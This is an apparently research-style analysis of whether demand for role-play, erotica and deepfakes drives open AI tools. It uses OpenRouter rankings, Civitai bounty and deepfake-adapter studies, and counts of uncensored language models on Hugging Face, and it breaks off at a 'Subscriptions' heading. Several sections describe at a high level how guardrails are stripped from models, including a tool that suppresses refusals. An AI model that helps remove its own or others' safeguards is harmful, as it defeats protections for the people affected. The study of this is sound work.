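SillyTavern, a front end that role-players wrote for themselves, came second in OpenRouter's *Roleplay Rankings* in May 2026 with 8.5 billion tokens. Janitor AI, a website where people create and chat with characters, came first with 31.2 billion, about half the total for the 18 applications listed. OpenRouter lists only applications that agree to tracking, and doesn't state the period the totals cover. Still, the ranking shows that a hobbyists' program can compete with commercial sites. Because Janitor AI's share is so large, a decision by that one site,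 such as recommending a different model, could noticeably shift the role-play data even if what users wanted hadn't changed.

This evidence weakens link 3 for guardrail removal and for tools that shrink models. It can't refute the link, because people who want an uncensored model mostly have to run it themselves, and OpenRouter doesn't record that use.

### Role-play in 2026

OpenRouter has not repeated the study, but it publishes rankings. In September 2026, OpenRouter's *Best AI Models for Roleplay (RP) and Creative Writing* (2026) listed a DeepSeek model with 2.07 trillion role-play tokens, apparently for one week. That was 28.9% of the total, which implies about 7.2 trillion role-play tokens across all models. These figures come from a third party's copy of the page, so they warrant more caution than the other figures here.

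DeepSeek's own releases accounted for 47% of role-play use, and Google's closed Gemini models for at least 7%. Every model the page lists by name was its maker's own release, so any community-made models would be in the remaining 32%, which the page groups as "others".

A newer ranking, OpenRouter's *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage*, listed two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Tencent's Hy4 as the top three models in November 2026. It is of limited use for measuring role-play demand because its token counts seem to cover all uses of each model, including programming. In September, Tencent's earlier Hy4 preview topped a similar list but was not named in the role-play leaderboard.

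Role-play has grown greatly in volume but shrunk as a share of traffic. The study's figures imply that it made up about 27% of all tokens in late 2025. Open models processed about 30% of all tokens, 52% of those were role-play, and open models handled 58% of all role-play (0.30 × 0.52 / 0.58 ≈ 0.27). In the week to 6 September 2026, the ten most-used models alone processed about 76 trillion tokens, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. If the role-play figure is for the same week, role-play was less than 10% of all tokens.

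The main reason is the growth of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human involvement. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that OpenRouter processed 790 trillion tokens in October 2026. Accounts that it classed as agentic produced 76% of them, up from 8% a year earlier. October's total was nearly 25 times January's, so OpenRouter processed about 7 trillion tokens a week in January. Role-play alone in September was about as large as all of OpenRouter's traffic in January.

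September's total was about 577 trillion tokens, since October's was 37% higher. If September had the same proportion of agentic traffic as October, and none of the role-play was agentic, role-play made up about 22% of non-agentic traffic. The comparable figure for late 2025 is 29%. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that people role-play on OpenRouter nearly as much as before, relative to other non-agentic uses.

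The application rankings also show the change. In early 2026, Janitor AI was the largest application OpenRouter listed publicly, just ahead of the programming agent Kilo Code. By March, Janitor AI had dropped out of the top three in OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings*, and the general-purpose agent OpenClaw was first.

This matters for the counterfactual in link 3. A year ago, role-players were arguably the largest group of open-model users on the platform. Now people running agents are much larger customers, and they want cheap open models for reasons that have little to do with refusals. Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models have grown from a small part of OpenRouter's usage in March 2026 to more than half. If role-players left, there would still be plenty of demand for hosting open models. That was probably less true in 2023, when hobbyists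 wrote many of the tools, but no comparable usage data exist for that year.

### What people do with closed services

Role-play is far less common on the big closed services. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated classifier to sort a sample of messages from consumer accounts. Games and role-play made up 0.4% of messages, and fiction writing made up 1.4%. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) found that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%.

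Part of the gap between 0.4% and 52% arises because OpenAI counted messages and OpenRouter counted tokens. A message late in a long story can use a hundred times as many tokens as a quick question. Even a 0.4% share of ChatGPT's use is also a lot of role-play, about 72 million messages a week, because its users sent about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025.

A similar estimate for OpenRouter gives about 350 million role-play requests a week in January 2026. It assumes that role-play was 27% of about 7 trillion tokens a week and that an average request used 5,400 tokens, as the study found for late 2025. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because it combines several rounded figures and role-play requests may be longer or shorter than average. Still, OpenRouter may handle more role-play than ChatGPT, even though it has about 1% of the world's AI traffic.

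Refusals may have pushed role-players out of ChatGPT and Claude, as link 2 predicts. Or role-players may have gone straight to services designed for characters and stories and never tried ChatGPT for that purpose, in which case their absence wouldn't show that refusals drove them away. Anthropic's rules barred erotic chats, so the figure for sexual role-play on Claude would probably be low whether or not its users wanted it.

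Both company studies also leave out specialised closed services such as Character.AI, which offer role-play with their own filters. Much of the demand that ChatGPT doesn't meet may go to these services rather than to open models. A single snapshot of a closed service can't distinguish people who stopped using it from those who never started. Distinguishing them would require records of the same users before and after a refusal. OpenAI and Anthropic could study such records but have not published them.

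### The people running models at home

The evidence so far concerns hosted models. When someone runs a model on their own computer, no company receives the prompt, so there is nothing to count or classify. Privacy is one of the main reasons to run a model at home, so people with the most sensitive uses are probably among those missing from the records.

Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that OpenRouter's records miss home use of models with fewer than 15 billion weights. These models lost share on OpenRouter, but people run them at home more than any other size, so their total use may have risen. Download counts from model hubs don't show how much people use a model, because someone can download it once and use it every night for a year, while a rented server may download it again each time it starts.

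The use missing from these records could be large. If 100,000 people each played through one 100-turn story a day at home, their models would process about 1.1 trillion tokens a week. By the estimates above, that is about as much as all the open-model role-play on OpenRouter at the start of 2026. No one has a reliable count of home role-players, so the real number could be far above or below 100,000.

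A survey could settle some of this by asking home users which models they run, whether a refusal led them to start, and whether they have ever published a tool or a model. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample these questions. Such a survey would be hard to do well because the easiest people to recruit are members of forums about local models, who are more enthusiastic and more likely to build things than people who just download a program. Some people would also hesitate to admit to using models for erotica, so it might help to ask first about privacy, cost and refusals in general, and to let people answer anonymously.

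## What the records of an image-model hub show

People who make pictures with models at home leave many records, unlike those who run language models. Many of them get their models from Civitai, a hub that opened in November 2022 and had about 3 million registered users two years later. Anyone can see a model's upload date, the tags its creator gave it, its download count and the pictures users have posted. Since October 2023, visitors have also been able to read users' offers to pay someone to make a model for them.

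Those requests are the most direct evidence available for link 3, the step from demand to tools. On Civitai, a single page can show what someone wanted, what they offered for it and whether anyone earned the reward. OpenRouter's figures don't show whether the people who use models also build anything, and it often takes some guesswork to say why the people in the case histories built what they did.

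### From a request to a reusable file

Civitai calls a paid request a bounty. Suppose a fan wants pictures of a minor character from an old comic, and no existing model can draw her. The fan posts a description, example pictures and a deadline, and offers a reward in Buzz, a site currency that costs a dollar per 1,000. Other users compete for it by captioning a small set of pictures of the character and training an adapter on them until the image model can draw her. The fan then rewards one or more of the entries. The fan can use a winning adapter to put the character in any number of new scenes, and if its maker publishes it, everyone else can use it too.

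Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties that users posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. Requesters asked for an adapter, a tool for generating images, in most of them (2,984) and for finished images in 1,475. They had paid out on 84.1% of all bounties by the time the researchers looked, so they usually got what they asked for.

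The researchers classed a bounty as not safe for work if Civitai had rated any of its example pictures R or higher, and 43% of bounties met that test. Including requests that were explicit only in their wording raised the share to 48% (47% for adapters alone). The weekly share passed half in September 2024 and kept rising.

Not all of this was sexual, because an R rating also covers graphic violence. When Ghosh and colleagues ran the example pictures through OpenAI's moderation system, it flagged sexual content in 1,092 (23%) of the 4,704 bounties that had pictures, and violence in 697. OpenAI's system is more lenient than Civitai's, and it checked only the pictures, so the share of sexual requests is probably between 23% and 48%. As far as the researchers could tell, only 24 of the not-safe-for-work requests (about 1%) were for images of real people.

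The sums were small. Not-safe-for-work bounties paid an average of $6.00 and the others $5.30, for totals of about $13,800 and $13,500. The real totals were higher, since some requesters seem to have paid extra entrants unofficially. Explicit requests roughly doubled the size of the bounty market, but the market could probably have existed without them, since other users put up about half the money, much of it for adapters. Some adapters, such as those that draw sexual poses, presumably would not have been made without explicit requests, because other users had no reason to pay for them.

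Bounties also account for very few of Civitai's adapters. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 221,304 adapters on the site in January 2025. If 84% of the adapter requests each led to one published file, bounties produced about 2,500 adapters, or just over 1% of the total. The other creators worked without a bounty, and because bounties paid only about $6 each, money probably wasn't the main attraction even for those who had one. These numbers fit von Hippel's idea of lead users better than they fit a profit motive.

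The busiest fifth of requesters posted 49% of the not-safe-for-work bounties and 53% of the rest. Demand for explicit material on Civitai was therefore no more concentrated among a few users than demand for other material.

Civitai now also lets users hire a creator directly to make a model, and holds the payment until the user accepts the work. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) traced a commission business connected to 668 models, most of them pornographic or based on copyrighted characters. Its order form listed prices for 649 characters and art styles, and its owners listed 914 completed commissions. That is almost a third of the total number of adapter requests that Ghosh and colleagues found, though some of the commissions may have been for innocent characters.

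A bounty is not evidence that another service refused the request. Ghosh and colleagues had no information about requesters' motives, and a fan may want a character that commercial image services draw badly. The requests therefore support link 3 without showing that links 1 and 2 came before it.

### The growth in images rated above PG

Wagner and Cetinic collected data on 40.6 million images and about 231,000 models published on Civitai between late November 2022 and December 2024. The site rates images PG, PG-13, R, X or XXX, and the researchers counted everything above PG as not safe for work.

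| Month | Images posted | Rated above PG | Share above PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 26,789 | 11,051 | 41% |
| July 2023 | 324,691 | 162,005 | 50% |
| January 2024 | 817,261 | 478,818 | 59% |
| June 2024 | 2,968,333 | 2,358,802 | 79% |
| December 2024 | 5,539,773 | 4,405,664 | 80% |

The share stayed near 50% for most of 2023, and about half of the two-year rise came between January and June 2024. The number of images rated PG grew from 15,738 in the first month of the table to 1.13 million in the last, so ordinary use of the site was also growing fast.

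The 80% includes pictures rated PG-13, a category that covers revealing clothes, violence and light gore, so it is not the share of pornography. A woman in a bikini and a knight with a bloody sword both count. Ghosh and colleagues counted requests instead of pictures and included only those rated R or higher, so their 43% can't be compared with the 80%.

The ratings are also imperfect. Civitai assigns them with Amazon's image-recognition software, other classifiers and some manual review. Wagner and Cetinic warn that such classifiers wrongly flag images of women as explicit more often than images of men. In a sample of 40,636 images, women outnumbered men by about six to one, and 85% of the images of women were rated above PG, compared with 74% of the images of men. Even if bias explained the whole gap, about three quarters of the images of women would still be rated above PG. Over-flagging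 of women therefore makes the share of images rated above PG somewhat too high, but it can't account for most of that share.

A change in the rating system would be a bigger problem, because it could produce a rise by itself. Among the men in the sample, the share rated above PG went from 36% in December 2023 to 76% in June 2024. Either stricter ratings or a sudden, large increase in risqué pictures of men could explain this. The December figure is also based on only about 70 men, so it may be partly due to chance.

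The figures cover only images that users chose to post. People who make explicit images for themselves may keep them private, so the figures may understate the explicit share of all images made. But Wagner and Cetinic cite earlier research showing that explicit images attract more attention on Civitai, which gives people a reason to post them and could raise the share. The figures are good evidence of what users post publicly on the site, but weaker evidence of what they make privately.

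### What the adapters are for

Apart from images, about 94% of what creators had published on Civitai was adapters, and about 4% was complete models. Wagner and Cetinic list the 30 most downloaded adapters. Six are plainly sexual, judging by their names and tags, and the name of one refers to digitally undressing people. Fourteen are general aids that fix badly drawn hands, add detail or prevent other common faults. The most downloaded adapter, with 594,253 downloads, is one of these aids and can be used for both sexual and non-sexual images.

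General aids, such as those that improve hands, are a spillover from demand for adult pictures if people who wanted such pictures made the aids. Nobody has checked whether they did, and anyone who makes pictures of people has a reason to want better hands.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, labelled 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand and found that only 619, or 4%, had names advertising sexual content. But they had searched for names containing "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" (an image model released in August 2024), which would miss many adapters for the fan-made models that hobbyists prefer for adult cartoons. Two of these fan-made models, Pony and Illustrious, were the base for 57% of the restricted-use models that Wang and colleagues found, counting only those that named their base.

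Training data give a much higher figure. Wagner and Cetinic looked at the 40,000 most downloaded models and found at least one sexual tag in about half of those whose training captions they could recover. This probably overstates how many creators were aiming for sexual pictures, because most of the captions they could trace came from software trained on the anime site Danbooru, and that software can add sexual tags without the creator asking for them.

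Danbooru's tags are used well beyond anime. Among the models of real people in this group, 42.6% had tags from its vocabulary. Software built on the collection, which contains a great deal of sexual material, also serves people with quite different aims, including moderators. Haidra, a network that pools computers to run AI models, has used one of the captioning programs to block abusive images.

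Creators can also hide what an adapter does. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) warns that uploaders may not disclose that they trained an adapter on explicit material or on a real person. The estimate from titles is 4% and the estimate from captions is about half, so adult content could account for anywhere from a small minority of Civitai's adapters to a very large one. There is strong evidence that creators make a lot of it, but the exact share is unknown.

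### Models of real people

Most of the demand for explicit content on Civitai is for invented characters. Demand for images of real people made without their consent should be counted separately.

Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which people had downloaded 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Four fifths of the models were LoRA adapters. Wagner and Cetinic searched by the site's "person of interest" flag instead and found 33,804 adapters, about 15% of all those on the site. The two counts overlap heavily, so adding them would double-count many models, but their agreement makes both more believable.

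Almost all of these models depict women. Of the models that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 2,083 were for generating a real person, and 2,008 of those (96%) were for generating a woman. Among the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted women. Some of the people targeted were not well known. One had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram, and 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported a bounty for someone with no significant public presence online.

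Neither set of researchers could determine how many of the models were used to make sexual images. Even while Civitai allowed models of real people, which it did until May 2025, it prohibited sexual depictions of them, so uploaders had an obvious reason to avoid the tags "nude" and "nsfw". They tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", but only 0.2% "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw". The count of 14.9 million downloads doesn't show what people did with the files.

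In the bounty records, Ghosh and colleagues found 323 requests for the likeness of a real person, 289 of them for women. They classed 299 as safe for work and 24 as not, but here too, a file requested with innocent example pictures may still be able to produce explicit ones. Real-person requests were the most concentrated of any kind, with the busiest fifth of requesters posting about 56% of them. Civitai banned real-person bounties in August 2024, but some were still on the site when the researchers wrote.

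The supply of these models was also concentrated. The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 uploaders, about half of whom had shared only one, while a single user had uploaded 975. Civitai's users tipped roughly $1,500 in total for all of these models, or about four cents per model.

Research on 4chan deals more directly with people who make sexual images of others without consent. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that 75% of requests for resources there were for tools that would let people generate images themselves. The most influential users shared adapters more often than any other resource, 797 times compared with 539 for other models. This demand also supports link 3, because people who want non-consensual imagery ask one another for the means to make more as well as consuming pictures.

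### What carries over to other uses

Wang and colleagues looked beyond Civitai, at eight hubs, and found 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for uses the hubs' own rules prohibit or restrict. They drew up ten categories of restricted content from those rules, searched for about ten keywords in each, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the results by their descriptions. People checked a sample of 500 results and found that 88% of GPT-5's labels were correct.

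About 76% of the models were for sexual or suggestive images and 38% were for copyrighted characters, with many in both categories. Only 935 were for real people's likenesses, far fewer than the earlier studies found, probably because the search ended a year after Civitai's ban and would miss models that don't advertise their purpose. There were also fewer distinct models than the total suggests, since about 41% were copies that one hub had taken from another and the researchers counted each version separately.

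Very few of the models had anything to do with crime or extremism: 46 were for images of intimidating criminal conduct, 14 for drugs and other regulated goods, and one for hate and extremism. The researchers used about the same number of keywords for each category, so the low counts aren't simply the result of a more thorough search for sexual content. Some criminals will describe their models less candidly, though, and a keyword search may miss those.

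Even the crime-related models only make pictures. An image adapter can't explain how to break into a computer or make a weapon, and nobody can load it into a language model to remove that model's guardrails. Non-consensual imagery is a serious harm, but link 5 concerns help with tasks such as cyberattacks, and 220,000 image adapters don't make that help more available. Skill in training adapters may carry over to language models, but LoRA was first used on language models, so the people who adapt them didn't need to learn it from Civitai's users.

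Restricted models are also used in other image-making software. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used at least one of 216 restricted models. They judged that only 15 of the projects were built for restricted purposes. The most common type was workflow software, in which users connect the steps of making an image. Developers may include models meant for adult pictures because they are good at other pictures too, or just because they are popular.

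The models may also add less than their descriptions suggest. Wang and colleagues compared 170 of them with 18 of their base models, using an AI judge to score each picture's harmfulness from 1 to 5. On the subjects each model was advertised for, the restricted models averaged 3.42 and the base models 3.07. Some of the base models were themselves fan-made and could already draw explicit scenes, so the comparison doesn't measure how far hobbyists have moved from the original releases.

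Five of the 15 projects built for restricted purposes were adult chat programs, which could connect the image hubs to the uncensored language models that matter for link 5. One of them paired an image model for adult anime with a language model whose guardrails somebody had removed, which its developers used for role-play. But so few projects can't show how much of the demand for uncensored language models comes from developers like these.

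## Counts of uncensored language models and who makes them

Three studies have counted the uncensored language models on Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found 11,598 in July 2025, Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found 8,608 in September 2025, and 10a Labs, with data up to early March 2026, found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies. The researchers disagreed about which models count as uncensored. The first two totals also combine originals with copies, and the three counts are much closer when copies are excluded.

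### What each study counted

All three studies counted repositories, which are pages on the hub that usually hold one model each. Sokhansanj's keyword search is easy to repeat, but it can include ordinary role-play models, and it misses unlocked models whose makers don't advertise them as unlocked.

Lin and colleagues used models' origins to identify uncensored ones with uninformative descriptions. They collected 17,104 models by searching for 15 terms, including "NSFW" and "lewd", and for the names of 41 mainstream models. They then mapped which models and datasets each one came from, and trained a classifier to use those connections. For example, an uncensored model fine-tuned on a dataset full of harmful answers was probably still uncensored. On models the researchers had labelled by hand, the classifier was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for keywords.

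However, Lin and colleagues defined the category so broadly that their list includes models nobody had modified to remove restrictions. Mistral 7B is on it because the French company Mistral released it without moderation. The list also includes GPT-Neo and GPT-J, the old EleutherAI models that NovelAI started from.

10a Labs counted only deliberately unlocked models. It searched in English, Chinese and Japanese, went through everything 15 prolific makers had published, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 rejected 30% of them as irrelevant. Nobody checked its decisions against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. The count also leaves out the first wave of hobbyist models from 2023, because it starts in January 2024.

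| Study | Data up to | Models | Compressed copies | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | 8,647 | 2,951 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | at least 4,609 | at most 3,999 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,182 | 8,164 | 4,018 |

The last row includes 547 merges as well as the originals and copies. In Sokhansanj's study, the copies are repositories with files in GGUF, the usual format for compressed models that people run at home.

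Without compressed copies, each study's count is about 3,000 to 4,000 models. The agreement is partly coincidence, because the studies cover different periods and Lin and colleagues' figure includes some ordinary models. Still, "a few thousand" is a better estimate than "over 11,000" of how many distinct uncensored models hobbyists and companies have made. Even with the copies included, Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were less than 0.5% of the more than 2 million models on the hub.

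### Downloads in scale

People had downloaded the uncensored models in Sokhansanj's study 43.1 million times, not counting 837 models with no available figures. That total is close to the 38.4 million downloads of a single successful mainstream model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small enough to run at home.

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total, four times as many. Much of the difference is due to their definition, which includes seven ordinary releases from Mistral and EleutherAI that account for 72.6 million of those downloads, or 40%. The original Mistral 7B alone has 20 million. Only one of the ten most downloaded models on their list, an early Pygmalion model with 3 million downloads, came from role-players.

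*Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the whole hub based on Hugging Face's own records, warns that automatic software also inflates download counts by repeatedly fetching some old models that hardly anyone uses. The study therefore counts at most one download per user per model per day, and finds 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Sokhansanj's 43.1 million would be about 2% of that. The true share is probably lower, because the public figures Sokhansanj used don't remove repeat downloads as strictly.

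### Many makers, few repackagers

According to 10a Labs, at least 1,055 accounts had published an original uncensored model by March 2026, and 61% of them had published only one. The 22 most productive accounts made 31% of the originals. Most makers seem to be individuals or small teams, but some are companies. Lin and colleagues mention two firms that uploaded several series of models for offensive security (attacking computer systems, which professionals also do to test defences). Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes a Palo Alto startup whose main selling point is that its models don't refuse requests. The startup built its latest model on an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier. The AI service Venice has commissioned an uncensored model from a hobbyist.

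Makers of uncensored models depend on large companies for base models, so their output follows what those companies release. Chinese models were the basis for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide availability, not to a preference for Chinese models. Sokhansanj found that uploads jumped after major open releases and slowed in 2025, when there were fewer notable releases. The number of uncensored models therefore partly reflects how many good open models are available to modify, regardless of what people want to do with them.

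Repackaging is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies, and the largest made 2,905 (36%). Only 24% of the makers also repackage. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but one maker's 192 models have about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each, while everyone else's average about two.

These copies make models hard to remove. The second-largest repackager's account and its 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but people can often find another copy of those models. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models on their list were also on at least one of five other hubs.

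Most of the big repackagers, however, don't specialise in uncensored models. The third-largest is a student in Cyprus who has converted more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted 364 as uncensored. The fourth is a community of about 4,000 people who convert models for Apple computers, and the fifth is a three-person automated service. Across the whole hub, three organisations that mainly repackage models, including the Apple community, had over 22% of downloads of newly created models in the year to August 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. People would clearly still compress models for home use even if no service refused requests.

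10a Labs may overstate how much of some accounts' output is uncensored. It reports 80% for the largest account, which would make that account a specialist. But the account's 2,905 uncensored models are 80% of only about 3,600, and the account seems to have had 5,401 models as early as 2024. 10a Labs also gives 6% for the student in Cyprus, though 364 out of 26,000 is 1.4%. It may have divided by the number of models its search found instead of each account's full output.

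### The request queue

The largest repackager has a public page where anyone can ask for a quantized (compressed) copy of a model. It is the clearest case of demand steering quantization because it shows both who asked for a copy and who made it. In *Quantize this🤓*, discussion number 524 on the page, Guilherme34 (2024) posted a link to a model on 30 December 2024 and got the answer "yup" the same day. By the time of 10a Labs' count there were about 3,000 discussions, so more than four fifths of them came in the roughly 14 months after that request.

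Not all the requests are for restricted uses. In one long thread, *Request model*, legolasyiu asked for copies of a dozen models, many of them the requester's own, with names that refer to mathematics, code and philosophy. The operator queued them all. Someone else in the thread asked for one of Nvidia's text-search models. Nobody has sorted the 3,000 discussions by purpose, but they are public, so a researcher could.

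Lewdiculous runs a separate queue for role-players. In *Model Requests*, Lewdiculous offers to compress models of up to 12 billion weights, preferably "in the creative/roleplay niche", and sends people with larger ones to the bigger queue. Here demand for role-play does determine which models a volunteer works on. Some of that role-play is presumably innocent, but Lewdiculous doesn't ask requesters what kind they have in mind.

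Requests in these queues influence which models get compressed more than they influence the invention of new compression methods. Both operators use compression software that other people wrote, and a request for another copy doesn't improve that software. The queues help role-players whose favourite model is too large for their graphics card, but they aren't evidence that role-players brought about quantization.

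Most copies were also made without a request. In *Info*, another discussion on the larger queue, sin2piusc asked whether people had requested all 5,401 models on the account and how much money it made. The operator replied that most weren't requests and that the service was essentially free, adding, "Nobody did them for me, so I had to make them myself." Another user said they lent the operator hardware at no charge because few private individuals could otherwise afford to run large models. This is the lead-user behaviour von Hippel describes, but the need was to run models on cheap hardware, and neither the operator nor the lender mentioned refusals.

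### Do people download the compressed copies?

Sokhansanj found signs of quantization, which compresses models so that they run more easily on home computers, in 47.5% of repositories, but these had only 10.1% of tracked downloads. That share should be higher if uncensored models are mainly for people with home computers. Perhaps many of the downloads were by people with expensive hardware, or by other model makers, who usually want the full weights so that they can modify them.

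However, the 10.1% is hard to reconcile with the same article's finding that the largest repackager alone had 21.5% of all tracked downloads, since its operator says the account does almost nothing but compress models. Sokhansanj inferred each model's precision from its name and description and treated those without clear labels as uncompressed, so many of the account's copies were probably misclassified or left out. The correct share is more likely at least a fifth.

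Even that figure would miss much home use, because many people get models through Ollama, a program that can install them from its own library with one command, and Hugging Face doesn't count those downloads. Yet a fifth would already be fairly high. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that quantized models had only about 12% of downloads among the hub's most popular models in 2025, up from 4% the year before. The evidence is too poor to say how much of the demand for uncensored models comes from people running them at home, but it doesn't show that the quantized copies go unused.

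### Growth since 2024

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered to suppress the internal pattern behind refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). By then they outnumbered models whose guardrails people had removed in other ways. Among original models in mid-2025, however, Lin and colleagues found 1,620 that people had trained or fine-tuned on uncensored data and only 548 altered by suppressing refusals.

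The change came largely from a program published by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who also wrote the DRY and XTC samplers. It automates the removal of guardrails, which had required a working knowledge of how models process text internally. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals.

| | 22 months before the tool | 4.5 months after |
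|---|---|---|
| Original uncensored models per month | about 89 | about 338 |
| Made with the tool | 0 | about 183 |
| Made in other ways or unknown | about 89 | about 155 |

The lower two rows are estimates that apply the tool's 54% share of originals in early 2026 to the whole later period. They suggest the tool accounts for about three quarters of the increase. Some of the "unknown" models may also come from the tool, because makers don't always state their method. The 89 is an average over nearly two years, so if output was already rising by late 2025, the tool's effect was smaller than the table implies.

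The number of makers also rose, from about 640 to over 1,055. People who used the tool published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned models to stop refusing. One account made uncensored versions of models from 72 families in 79 days.

That pace makes the recent growth a poor measure of demand. In 2023, making an uncensored role-play model meant collecting dialogue and paying for training, so whoever made one must have badly wanted it. Now that unlocking a model takes a few minutes, an enthusiast can publish dozens that nobody needs. The newer models also aren't tailored to any particular use. Fine-tuning a model on erotic dialogue makes it good at writing erotic dialogue, whereas suppressing refusals is meant to leave its other abilities unchanged, so the same model can serve a novelist or a penetration tester.

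Weidmann's reasons for making the tool are mostly political. Michigan Public reports that he objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and fears that powerful people will have unrestricted models while everyone else goes without. He had written software that role-players used, so the role-play community may have contributed by drawing him into the field. But he doesn't give erotica as a reason, and no one appears to have commissioned the tool.

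Applications grew on a different schedule. 10a Labs searched GitHub for projects that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model and found 1,643. Developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, several months before Weidmann's tool appeared, so the tool can't have caused the acceleration. 10a Labs points to Ollama, which was becoming easier to use then. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, and those for 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face.

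The choice of models supports this explanation. Of the applications, 499, or 30%, use a single family of models made by Eric Hartford, largely because it is in Ollama's library. Developers chose convenient models and ignored most of the thousands of alternatives. But 10a Labs didn't compare these projects with applications built on ordinary models. AI coding tools were making all kinds of software easier to write in 2025, which could also explain some of the increase.

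### What the models and applications are for

The two studies that sorted uses seem to disagree about whether adult role-play or cybersecurity is more common. In Lin and colleagues' data, 3,446 models are labeled for adult role-play and 2,411 for sexual content, but only 413 for offensive security. They also found 52 web services that use uncensored models, 37 of which offer sexual role-play. In 10a Labs' data, only 92 of 1,643 applications are for adult role-play or storytelling, while 257 are cybersecurity tools.

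Lin and colleagues also looked at GitHub, though, and there the two studies agree closely about sexual uses.

| What researchers counted | Total | Adult role-play | Adult storytelling | Hacking or security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models on Hugging Face (Lin) | 11,598 | 3,446 (30%) | 2,369 (20%) | 413 (4%) |
| Web services (Lin) | 52 | 37 (71%) | 8 (15%) | 10 (19%) |
| GitHub applications (Lin) | 229 | 11 (5%) | 3 (1%) | none classed as malicious |
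| GitHub applications (10a Labs) | 1,643 | 76 (5%) | 16 (1%) | 257 (16%) |

Sexual role-play is common among models and websites but rare among the programs people publish on GitHub, so the difference is mostly between the places studied, not the research teams.

GitHub is a bad place to look for demand for sexual chat. Someone who wants to role-play at home can install SillyTavern, which works with almost any model, and doesn't need to write another program. Companies that sell adult chat have good reason to keep their code private. Programmers are also more likely than most people to want security tools. The largest group in 10a Labs' data, 37% of the applications, is general uncensored chatbots, and many of their users may want sexual conversation. The count of 92 is therefore a minimum.

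The web figures are skewed in the opposite direction. Lin and colleagues gathered their candidates from seven directories of AI services, including everything on two that list only sexual chatbots. They could identify the underlying model for only 65 of the 188 candidates, by reading settings pages and user discussions or by monitoring network traffic. Role-play sites often let customers choose between named models, which probably made them easier to identify than services that hide their models. The 71% accurately describes the 52 services but can't be applied to uncensored services in general.

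The model labels also have several problems. Lin and colleagues chose search terms that favour sexual models, and their "role-play" category includes dark and self-harm themes. A model can have more than one label, so the categories can't be added. Copies are a bigger problem, because three quarters of the listed models are compressed versions of others and usually repeat the original's description. If one role-play model has 20 copies and one hacking model has a single copy, the count is 21 role-play models and 2 hacking models, although only one of each is an original.

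Still, the gap between 3,446 and 413 is more than eightfold, and only a large bias could account for all of it. If role-play models do have more copies, that is also evidence of what repackagers and their users want. The hub's own warnings give a lower but still large figure for adult content, marking 1,916 of the models, or 17%, as not suitable for all audiences. The most common label, general uncensored content, was on 5,056 models and does not indicate how anyone planned to use them.

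Adult role-play is therefore probably the largest specific purpose that makers of uncensored models advertise. This supports part of link 3, since people do build models for it, but the 10a Labs data give some reason to doubt that they also build the programs for removing guardrails or compressing weights. The GitHub projects for adult role-play and storytelling are small and scattered, averaging 3.7 stars each (users give stars to projects they like). 10a Labs describes this group as using repackaged models without contributing originals.

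That description would be too harsh for role-players in general. The adult project with the most stars runs on a model fine-tuned specifically for explicit content. MythoMax, the hobbyist merge recommended for role-play, runs in 18 of the 52 web services, more than any other uncensored model. Role-players' conversations have also become training material. Lin and colleagues found 28 datasets of harmful or explicit text copied from sites such as Reddit, role-play forums and character chat services.

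## Who pays for the models and tools

A company can sell adult role-play without paying anyone who makes the models. The role-play merge MythoMax, for example, is free to download, so the sites that run it may charge for every conversation and pay its maker, Gryphe, nothing. High revenues therefore aren't enough to establish link 3, that restricted uses pay for tools, because the money also has to reach someone who builds them.

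### Subscriptions

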